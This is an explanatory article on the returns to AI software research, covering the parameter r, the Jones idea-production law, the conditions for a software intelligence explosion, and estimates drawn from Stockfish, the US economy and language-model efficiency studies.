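# Returns to AI software research and whether a leading lab's advantage compounds

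## What the returns parameter is and why it matters to competing labs

The returns to AI software research are the gains in software efficiency that an AI company gets from putting more effort into research. Companies improve AI systems mainly by buying more and faster chips and by finding better software, meaning training methods, model designs and code that get more performance from the same chips. Researchers measure the returns to software research with the parameter *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. Interest in *r* has grown as AI systems take over parts of AI research, because better software then supplies more research labour, which produces better software. This loop speeds up if *r* is above one and slows down if *r* is below one.

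The loop could also affect competition. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay supporting strict limits on chip sales to China. He wrote that if China cannot get millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies may for a while be alone in having the most powerful models, and because AI systems can eventually help to build smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes the line as evidence that industry insiders expect self-improving AI, but omits his hedge that this is "at least the possibility". Amodei was also writing about blocs of countries, one of them short of chips. The claim that a company with slightly better software than a rival, and about as many chips, could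 make its lead permanent needs separate support.

A small lead can last in that way only if research by AI systems speeds up the progress of the lab that owns them, and if this speed-up helps the leader more than a rival that makes the same progress some months later. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists a widening gap between a leading AI system and one a few months behind among the dangers of self-improving AI. Comparing two labs' progress requires an equation from growth economics that describes the progress of one lab.

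### The law of idea production

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to repair a flaw in earlier theories. Those theories implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, and the record of the industrialised countries did not bear this out. His replacement allows new ideas to become harder to find as old ones pile up. The version for software below comes from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article by a research institute that tracks trends in AI:

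$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta\,A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of *A*, its proportional gain per unit of time. A homeowner who wants to burn less gas is a reasonable analogy for the rest of the equation.

*A* is efficiency. For the house, it is the inverse of the gas needed to keep the rooms at 20 degrees, so halving the gas doubles *A*. For AI, it is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute (the amount of calculation that chips perform) a lab needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Amodei describes the same quantity in terms of money. With an idea worth a "2x compute multiplier", a lab can spend $5 million to reach a coding score that would otherwise cost $10 million.

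*E* is research input, which corresponds to the homeowner's hours of work. A lab's input combines researchers, AI labour and experimental compute, which is the compute used for research runs rather than the final training run of a released model.

The exponent λ measures how much faster discovery gets when more research is done at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, but if λ is 0.5, a lab has to quadruple its effort to double its pace. Economists call this loss of efficiency "stepping on toes", and much of it comes from people duplicating each other's work.

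The exponent β measures how quickly further proportional gains become harder to find. When insulating a house, for example, people start with draught strips and loft insulation because they are cheap and save a lot. The next halving of the gas bill may take new windows, and the one after that new walls. If β is zero, ideas never get harder to find, while if β is one, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. The standard example is the computer chip. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

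The remaining parameter, θ, is a scale factor for how much progress a unit of effort yields, like the homeowner's skill with tools. A higher θ makes progress faster but does not affect whether growth speeds up or slows down, so the argument over AI depends on λ and β.

### Why *r* counts doublings

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, the study behind Epoch's article, solve the law exactly. Multiply both sides by $A^{\beta}$, and the left-hand side becomes the rate of change of $A^{\beta}/\beta$. Adding up the changes from time 0 to time *t* gives

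$$\frac{A(t)^{\beta}-A(0)^{\beta}}{\beta}=\theta\int_0^t E(s)^{\lambda}\,ds$$

Progress in $A^{\beta}$ is thus a running total of past research, with each moment's effort raised to the power λ. Now suppose that research input grows at a steady rate $g_E$. The integral works out to $(E(t)^{\lambda}-E(0)^{\lambda})/(\lambda g_E)$, and once *A* and *E* have both grown far beyond their starting values, the starting terms stop mattering. What remains is

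$$A(t)\;\propto\;E(t)^{\lambda/\beta}$$

The exponent λ/β is the returns parameter *r*. Doubling *E* multiplies *A* by $2^{r}$, which is the same as *r* doublings.

At *r* = 0.5, each doubling of research input multiplies efficiency by about 1.4, so a lab needs four times the input to double efficiency. At *r* = 1, efficiency doubles with each doubling of input, and at *r* = 2 it quadruples. After ten doublings of input, efficiency is 32 times higher if *r* is 0.5 and about a million times higher if *r* is 2.

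A lab that permanently doubles its research input also ends up, in the long run, with $2^{r}$ times the efficiency it would otherwise have had. Its growth rate still falls every year, because constant effort adds only a constant amount to $A^{\beta}$ each year. As long as β is above zero, a fixed staff of human researchers cannot keep software improving at a steady percentage rate. Jones reached the corresponding conclusion for whole economies, where the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population grows.

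Under steady growth, *r* equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *E*. Erdil and colleagues call estimating *r* this way the naive method and recommend it only for rough work. In their best-documented case, it gives a value about three times as high as a more careful estimate.

### Closing the loop

In everything so far, research input comes from outside: somebody hires the people. Epoch AI then replaces the people with AI systems. If AI does all the research, and the lab has a fixed stock of compute *c* to run it on, research input is that compute multiplied by the efficiency with which the systems use it:

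$$E=cA$$

Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the Jones law gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta\,c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Only *A* changes over time on the right-hand side, and its exponent is λ − β. If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above one, the growth rate rises as *A* rises. If λ equals β, *A* drops out and growth is exponential at a constant rate. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as *A* rises.

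Following the loop once gives the same result without algebra. When software efficiency doubles, research labour doubles with it, and the doubled labour yields *r* further doublings of efficiency. If *r* is above one, each doubling produces more than one further doubling. Epoch calls the accelerating case "foom" and the slowing case "fizzle", names it borrows from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. Economists call exponential growth at exactly *r* = 1 a knife-edge, because the slightest change in λ or β would end it.

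The table shows the three cases from the closed-loop equation, assuming λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months. The figures follow from these assumptions and are not forecasts.

| *r* | β | Months for the first four doublings | Efficiency after two years | Efficiency after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 3 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 times | 8 times |
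| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 5.8 times | 68 times |

After two years, the slowest and fastest paths are still within a factor of two of each other, but a year later they differ by a factor of 17. It will therefore be hard to estimate *r* from the early months of automated research.

### What infinity means here

In the bottom row each doubling takes about 29 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period: 12 + 8.5 + 6 + 4.2 and so on adds up to about 41 months. This is hyperbolic growth. An exponential curve, however steep, has a finite value on every date. A hyperbolic curve runs up against a vertical line, a singularity, at the time

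$$t^{*}=\frac{1}{(\lambda-\beta)\,g_0}$$

where $g_0$ is the growth rate at the moment when the loop closes. The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. The sign of λ − β, and so the direction of travel, depends only on whether *r* is above one, but the pace depends on the size of λ − β. A field with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25 also has an *r* of 2, yet from the same first doubling it would take about 75 months to reach the vertical line and not 41. Two labs, or two forecasters, can agree on *r* and still disagree by years.

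Software efficiency will not become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the date of the singularity much as physicists treat infinities in their equations, as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then. The job may require some minimum amount of compute, however good the software, and efficiency growth would slow near that limit, bending the curve into an S. Until one of the model's assumptions fails, a hyperbola can still fit well over a short period in which capability increases greatly.

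The equation assumes that feedback is continuous, which seems sure to fail in practice because labs improve their systems in rounds. In each round they design a change, train a model with it, test the model and use it to work on the next change. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that if these rounds cannot shrink towards zero length, no singularity occurs however large the gain per round, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Growth can still be faster than any exponential. An *r* above one is therefore a much stronger reason to expect acceleration than to expect a singularity.

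*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up while human labour and compute stay fixed. Many other writers use "software intelligence explosion" more loosely, for self-sustaining acceleration that comes from software improvements alone. The looser sense is the one that matters for competition, because a lab can leave a rival behind without reaching infinite efficiency.

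The step *E* = *cA* also assumes that AI systems do every part of the research, without waiting for humans, and that the cost of running them falls in proportion to the cost of training them. Epoch AI warns that some measures of software progress cover only training. Amodei reports that the two costs do fall together, citing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on almost all benchmarks at roughly a tenth of the price. But the price of using a model can differ from the cost of running it, and one pair of models is better evidence that the two costs fall together than that they fall in proportion.

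The most contested assumption is that research consists only of thinking. Labs also test ideas on chips, and better software may do little to reduce the compute those tests need. Epoch AI acknowledges that in that case its simple model would overstate the case for acceleration. Holding compute fixed, by contrast, understates it, because labs keep buying chips, so research input could grow faster than efficiency.

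### The same threshold in other symbols

These papers use different notation. Whitfill and Wu write the law for $dA/dt$ instead of for the growth rate, with an exponent φ on *A*. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate and lowers that exponent by one, so φ = 1 − β, and their condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as *r* > 1. Erdil and colleagues use *I* for research input, while Cunningham and colleagues use *E* for experimental compute alone.

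More confusingly, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines *r* as 1 + λ − β, not λ/β. Both definitions have a threshold of one, so the difference can go unnoticed, but they can give different values. When λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the first gives 1.5 and the second gives 2.

Estimates of "returns" also differ in what they include. In one of their cases, Whitfill and Wu give compute a fixed weight γ in research effort and labour the remaining 1 − γ. Automation multiplies only the labour, so the condition becomes φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, or equivalently (1 − γ)λ/β > 1. With γ at one half, an *r* of 2 becomes 1, so an estimate of 1 that includes this adjustment and an estimate of 2 that omits it may describe the same lab.

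Cunningham and colleagues instead multiply the return to research by two elasticities, the response of research effort to AI capability and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and compare the product with one. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. Writing *E* = *cA* amounts to assuming that these two elasticities multiply to exactly one. From here on, *r* means λ/β with no deduction for compute.

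### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965, reasoning that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff quantified a similar idea. If computing speed doubles in two years, and the faster machines then complete the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, speed becomes infinite after four years. The closed loop produces this sequence when λ is one and β is zero, meaning that ideas never get harder to find.

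Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's "unquestionably" because, even when machines do all the research, diminishing returns or a shortage of some other input can make the loop die down. Bloom and colleagues' evidence makes a β of zero hard to defend. Across the industries, products and firms they studied, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply.

In 2017, economists led by Philippe Aghion worked out the conditions under which automation could make economic growth explosive. In 2023, Tom Davidson built one of the early formal models of how quickly AI might take off once it contributes to its own development. Epoch AI credits him with the phrase "software singularity" for the case in which software alone sustains the acceleration on a fixed stock of compute. Good had treated runaway improvement as a matter of definition, but these models made it depend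 on a quantity that researchers can estimate, *r*. The estimates fall close to 1, the threshold for a software singularity. For the chess program Stockfish, where Epoch has the best data, it estimates *r* at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

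## Measuring how fast AI software improves

To estimate *r*, researchers start with a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency. For large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, published estimates range from about a doubling to a twentyfold gain each year. The same lab's *r* can be above or below the threshold of one depending on which estimate is used.

### The standard procedure

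In the most direct method, researchers choose a level of performance, such as a test score, and look for models that reached it in successive years. They find or estimate the compute used to train each model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and treat the yearly fall as a gain in efficiency. If reaching that level took 8 × 10²³ FLOP one year and 2 × 10²³ the next, efficiency rose fourfold.

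Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach and gives an example of how it can fail. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. Ho doubts that the difference between the two models reflects software progress at all. Labs seldom publish their training compute, so most such lines are based on a handful of points, many of which are estimates.

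A different method starts from capability. Researchers work out how much capability rises when a lab uses more compute with the same software, and they treat any further growth in capability as software progress. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital leaves unexplained. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the relationship as

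$$C=k\ln F+b$$

where *C* is a model's capability score, *F* is its training compute, *k* is the gain in capability from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the software. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a lab can stay at the same capability while ln *F* falls by Δ*b*/*k*. The compute it needs then falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). As long as the equation holds, fixing the performance level and taking the unexplained growth give the same answer.

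The equation needs capability scores that stay comparable over many years, but the best models approach full marks on most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) within a year or two. Ho, Denain and their co-workers therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that a model scores about 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model.

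Estimating *k* requires models that differ in compute but share the same software and data. Only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough public data, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168, and the software quality of leading models rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was exp(0.297/0.168), or a factor of about 6.

That answer depends heavily on *k*. A low *k* means that compute accounts for little of the growth in capability, so software must account for more. The *k* of Llama 2 gives software progress of a factor of 4 per year, and the *k* of Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no gain to a factor of 50 per year.

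### The published estimates

Many calculations of *r* rely on an older estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The evaluations measured loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. The paper fits a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text, and lets the effective size of each input grow at its own steady yearly rate. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times text, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of efficiency. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which most writers round to 3.

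This figure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text. The data end in 2023, before labs released models that reason at length before answering. Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, but the largest gain between any two models in the data was less than half that.

Later estimates are mostly higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how the length of tasks that AI systems can complete depends on compute and algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues quote its rate of software progress as a factor of 3.5 a year for pretraining and post-training combined, where post-training is the later stage in which labs tune a model and teach it to reason. Epoch AI lists the same work at a factor of 3 a year, with a range from 2 to 40, and classes it as mostly pretraining.

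Ho's best guess for the whole stack, in his 2026 article, is a gain of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He based this judgement on the other estimates and a few cases. One case is gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a broad knowledge test, which suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The highest estimate in Ho's survey is from Aaron Scher, who used the lines-on-a-graph method in 2025. Scher found a median of 16 times a year, and his overall guess was 20.

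The only estimate built from new experiments is lower. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods. They found that software improved about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023 for small training runs, and 3,360-fold when they extrapolated to the largest runs.

The table converts each yearly gain *x* into doublings (log₂ *x*) and into a continuous growth rate (ln *x*), which the naive method for *r* uses.

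| Estimate | Method | What it covers | Gain per year | Doublings per year | ln *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law fitted to past models | Pretraining | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | Whole stack, or mostly pretraining | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025, small runs | Experiments | Pretraining | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
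| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025, largest runs | Experiments, extrapolated | Pretraining | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability growth that compute leaves unexplained | Mostly pretraining | 6 (1 to 50) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement from a survey | Whole stack | 10 (2 to 50) | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines on a graph | Mostly pretraining, catching up to an old level | 16 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

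Most of these figures are estimated from past models, which labs did not build as experiments. The 2024 estimate, for example, assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and Ho concedes that the true rate could be as much as nine times lower. The estimates vary partly because of statistical error and partly because they measure different things.

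### Gains that appear only at large scale

The extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues is based on a comparison of LSTMs and Transformers. Until about 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one piece at a time. Labs then moved to the Transformer, which relates all the pieces of a text to one another at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and found that the loss above an unavoidable minimum falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs.

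With these exponents, the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer grows roughly as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.4. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore more than doubles each time its training run becomes ten times larger.

At the typical compute level of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, moving from LSTMs to an early Transformer multiplied efficiency by 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better split of compute between larger models and more text, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all the other innovations in the study together contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose value grows with scale, account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured in logarithms. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain is about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, would give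 in ten years.

Much of what the older studies count as steady invention may therefore be growing gains from a few old ideas as labs bought more chips. Existing calculations of *r* attribute those gains to research effort, so Ho thinks they overstate what research alone can achieve. If the gains depend on growing compute, a lab with fixed compute may not get them, as the section on scarce compute discusses.

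The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. As training compute grows, the efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 per cent a year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2, a growth rate of zero. A rate of software progress is therefore hard to interpret without a reference model and a scale.

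The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and Ho objects that the conclusions about leading models extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by raising and lowering the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent. With the curve anchored at a compute level they had measured, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, or 1.8 to 2.6 times a year. They have also revised the study since others began to quote it. Epoch AI quotes the study's frontier rate as 2.23 times a year, while Cunningham and colleagues quote 2.5 at the frontier and 1.5 at small scale.

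### Gains that come from better data

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If AI software became 10 times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs look fairly similar. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the difference lies in the training data. Labs used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter their text heavily and add synthetic data, which other AI models write to teach specific skills.

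The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues cannot show how much better data contributed, because a model that reaches the same loss with less text may have learned more from each page or been trained on better pages. Gundlach and colleagues compared training methods on a single collection of web text, so their experiments cannot show this either. They cite other researchers' work in which one carefully filtered collection had a claimed gain of 10 times, though most of the older web collections in the same comparison were within a factor of 3 of one another. Ho accepts that data matter a great deal but doubts that they explain everything, since some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data still found very fast progress.

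Whether the gains come from data matters for *r* because data cost money. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated environments in which models practise tasks. An estimate that counts the gains from data as output but leaves this spending out of research input overstates how productive research is.

It also affects how long the gains can last. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, while labs may be able to keep producing more post-training data, possibly with help from AI systems.

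### What the estimates leave out

Estimates based on pretraining miss some of the largest recent improvements. In Ho's survey, a single post-training innovation usually improves performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. The first reasoning models' gains on difficult science and mathematics questions were equivalent to roughly 10 times more training compute, though the models cost much more to run. Labs have published too little about their post-training compute for anyone to calculate a reliable yearly rate. Anthropic has informally estimated 3 times a year for post-training, but gave no reasoning.

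The figures also leave out the cost of running a finished model, which the section on research done by AI systems covers. Even within training, an efficiency measure based on FLOP misses software that saves time and electricity without changing the number of calculations, such as a faster way of moving numbers around inside a chip.

### Catching up and pushing ahead

Unlike the other figures, Scher's high figure measures how little compute later models need to reach a level that an earlier model had reached. A later lab knows the level is possible, and it can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT and used about 3 per cent of its training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

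Distillation makes it cheaper to reach a level of capability that has already been achieved, but it does not help a lab surpass its own best model, because the student model needs a better model to learn from. The rate of catching up is therefore a poor measure of how fast a leader can advance, although it is some evidence of how quickly a follower can close the gap.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate to measure progress at the frontier. The result still depends on which models count as the frontier. It is 6 times a year using the most capable models at each date, and about 9 times a year using the models with the most efficient software at each date.

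A small, public target avoids several of these problems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how long it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 did in 2019. They report that this time fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, so training became roughly 2.5 times faster each year, or 1.35 doublings in speed. The target stayed the same, and the measure does not require guessing how much compute went into a lab's secret model.

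The record still has limits as a measure of *A*. It counts time, not compute, so faster chips would shorten it even if the software stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues give the figure in a footnote without citing a source or saying whether the hardware stayed the same. They warn that a fuller measure would include what models can do beyond predicting text, and how the gains change with scale. Reproducing GPT-2 quickly is also weak evidence of how fast labs can build models better than any that exist.

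The 700-fold gain is also much larger than the effect of later innovations in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of the gain came from replacing LSTMs. When they undid four changes that labs had adopted since 2017, their small models became only 1.33 times less efficient. Most of the gain presumably comes from things their experiment left out, such as better data, newer training methods, faster chips and tuning for this one target.

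### Choosing an output measure

Anyone who wants to calculate *r* from one of these figures can check the following:

1. Choose a target that fits the question. Frontier models are the better guide to whether progress speeds up, and an old performance level is the better guide to how fast rivals catch up.
2. State the reference model and the size of the training run, and avoid applying a rate from the largest runs to small ones.
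3. Make output and input cover the same work. If the gains include post-training or better data, research input should include the people, chips and money behind them.
4. Leave out distilled models, or add the compute of the models they learned from.
5. Use the same years for both. Ho, Denain and their co-workers found that the capabilities of leading models grew nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so a software rate that ends in 2023 may not match recent hiring.
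6. Keep the range as well as the central figure.

Cunningham and colleagues assume in their rough calibration that research input triples each year. If software also improves threefold each year, *r* is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. If it improves tenfold, *r* is ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1.

The ratio between the two results does not depend on how fast research input grows, because the same growth rate divides both. Ho writes that correcting the older figure from 3 to 10 should raise estimates of *r* "several-fold", but it would only about double them, because the logarithm of 10 is about twice the logarithm of 3.

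Uncertainty about the rate of software progress makes *r* uncertain too. If research input triples each year, *r* is 0.6 at the low end of Ho's interval (2x a year) and 3.6 at the high end (50x a year). It is about 0.7 at the frontier rate of Gundlach and colleagues and 1.6 at the sixfold rate from the Llama-based estimate.

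## Measuring research input and computing the parameter from past progress

No lab publishes how much research it does, so researchers estimating *r* use proxies for it, such as tests of a chess program, authors of papers, or staff and spending at OpenAI. If they have measurements of input and software progress from many dates, they can fit λ and β to the time series. If they have only average growth rates, they assume steady progress and divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of input.

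### Fitting the law to a time series

Taking logarithms turns the law of idea production into a sum:

$$\ln\left(\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}\right)=\ln\theta-\beta\ln A+\lambda\ln E$$

A researcher who knows *A* and *E* on many dates can fit θ, β and λ to the data. Periods in which input and efficiency move differently are the most useful. If input jumps while efficiency has barely changed, the change in the pace of progress gives λ. If input stays flat for years while efficiency rises, any slowdown in progress gives β. Because the law has three unknowns, Erdil and colleagues require efficiency measurements on at least four dates, and more to allow for random noise.

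Ordinary regression on this equation fails whenever efficiency falls, because a negative growth rate has no logarithm. Erdil and colleagues therefore build random shocks into the law itself and estimate its parameters by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed history most probable.

If input and efficiency rise in step, more effort always coincides with harder ideas, so even a long record can determine the ratio λ/β but not the two exponents separately. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that if the logarithms of input and efficiency have a correlation of ρ, *n* observations are only as useful for telling the exponents apart as *n*(1 − ρ²) uncorrelated ones. In the standard data on American researchers and productivity, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of figures are equivalent to about three. The speed of any acceleration remains unknown because it depends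 on λ − β.

### Dividing the growth rates

Cunningham and colleagues derive the shortcut by asking how each side of the logarithmic equation changes over time. The constant ln θ drops out, ln *A* rises at the growth rate of efficiency, $g_A$, and ln *E* rises at the growth rate of input, $g_E$. This leaves

$$\frac{d\ln g_A}{dt}=\lambda g_E-\beta g_A$$

If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the left-hand side is zero and the two terms on the right are equal. Dividing gives

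$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

If the growth rate of efficiency is itself changing, the same equation gives the size of the mistake:

$$r=\frac{g_A}{g_E}+\frac{1}{\beta g_E}\frac{d\ln g_A}{dt}$$

When progress is slowing down, the last term is negative and the shortcut overstates *r*. When progress is speeding up, the shortcut understates it.

The error can be large, as the homeowner with the gas bill shows. Someone who spends the same number of hours on insulation every year still cuts the bill every year, though by less each time. Their hours do not grow, so dividing by the growth in hours would give an infinite return, however hard further savings have become to find. The shortcut works only after effort has grown steadily for long enough that the growth rate of efficiency has settled. The gap between that growth rate and its steady value closes at a rate of roughly λ*g*<sub>E</sub>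 a year, so the shortcut is safest where input grows fast and λ is large.

### Chess, the best-documented case

Erdil and colleagues have data on the progress of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. Each time the developers add an improvement, they estimate how much it raises the program's Elo, a rating that predicts how well one player will score against another. They have also worked out how much Elo the program gains from more computing time. Erdil and colleagues combined the two, counting a gain of Δ Elo points as an efficiency gain of exp(Δ/143). A gain of about 100 points therefore counts as a doubling, because the older version would need about twice the computing time to play as well. This gave them 255 measurements of *A*.

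They measured research input by counting the tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where the project tries out proposed changes. Efficiency jumped suddenly in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network that evaluates positions. A model that allows only small random steps would not account for this jump correctly, so theirs also allows occasional large upward steps.

The best fit has λ at 0.392 (standard error 0.079) and β at 0.476 (standard error 0.066). With these values, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31 per cent, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28 per cent. The ratio λ/β is 0.825 (standard error 0.15), which was rounded to 0.83 earlier. This is only 1.2 standard errors below the threshold of one, so the estimate is too imprecise to establish whether Stockfish falls short of it.

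The data do contain some evidence that input matters. If tests had no effect on progress, estimating λ would improve the fit this much over fixing it at zero only about four times in a thousand. Erdil and colleagues also fitted both versions to the first 80 per cent of the data and checked them on the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version in which tests matter, which is a modest advantage.

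Stockfish also shows how the shortcut can fail. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so the shortcut gives 0.55/0.23, or about 2.4, compared with the fitted value of 0.83. According to the fitted exponents, progress was slowing throughout. At those average rates, the growth rate of efficiency would be falling by about 17 per cent a year, towards a steady value of about 19 per cent. Because input grows so slowly and λ is so low, the gap to that value takes nearly eight years to halve, so a decade of data is too short for the shortcut to work.

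Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight than any other software case, and it considers the result weak evidence against a software singularity if AI research resembles work on chess programs. The estimate may confuse cause and effect, because developers may run more tests when the program seems to have room for improvement. Erdil and colleagues could not find a way to correct for this or tell which way it biases the result. They also found that estimates change substantially with the assumed pattern of random shocks.

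Finally, the input is the number of tests run. Every test uses computing time, so the 0.83 is a return to running more tests. A lab that doubled its AI researchers without buying chips could not run twice as many tests of the same size.

### The whole American economy

Bloom and colleagues estimated the same parameter for the United States as a whole. They measured output as total factor productivity, the unexplained part of economic growth. For input, they roughly estimated the number of researchers by dividing national investment in intellectual property by the wages of university-educated men. Assuming λ is 1, they found a β of about 3.1, so *r* is about 0.32.

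Erdil and colleagues applied other methods to the same data, for 1948 to 2014. The shortcut of dividing productivity growth (1.41 per cent a year) by growth in research input (5.15 per cent) gives 0.27. Maximum likelihood gives about 0.25. The three figures are close because the economy has been much nearer to steady growth than Stockfish has.

Despite this agreement, the data do not pin down *r* precisely. When Erdil and colleagues refitted their model to 100 resampled versions of the record, six had a negative λ, which would mean that more researchers slow progress. The standard error of *r* was 17.4 and should strictly be infinite, because *r* is a ratio and its denominator, β, may be close to zero. When they kept only the versions with a positive λ, the standard error fell to 0.056. A test could not reject the hypothesis that research input has no effect on productivity (*p* = 0.13).

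The figure of 0.25 is therefore precise only if one assumes that the number of researchers drives productivity. Bloom and colleagues knew that matching inputs to outputs is difficult. They wanted to study the falling price of light, for example, but could not build a series covering all the research behind it, from electric generators to LEDs.

Epoch AI infers that the returns to software research may be much higher than the returns to research in general. That seems a fair reading of the central figures, but it does not show that the returns to software research are above one. The American record also comes from an economy where research input and productivity grew by a few per cent a year. Input at an AI lab can triple in a year, and nobody has tested whether the law holds when input grows that fast.

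### Four fields with one growth rate each

Most kinds of software have no record like Stockfish's. Erdil and colleagues looked at four fields in which they had a single average rate of progress:

- In computer vision, software that recognises what is in images, training efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022.
- In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, the number of attempts needed to learn a task halved every 11 months between 2015 and 2019.
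- SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, doubled in efficiency about every two years between 1997 and 2018.
- Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under fixed limits, became nine times as efficient in 20 years, a doubling every 6.3 years.

They measured input by counting the authors who had published on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. The shortcut gives 1.45 for computer vision, which implies that the number of authors grew by about 90 per cent a year, and 4.17 for SAT solvers, which implies growth of only about 9 per cent a year.

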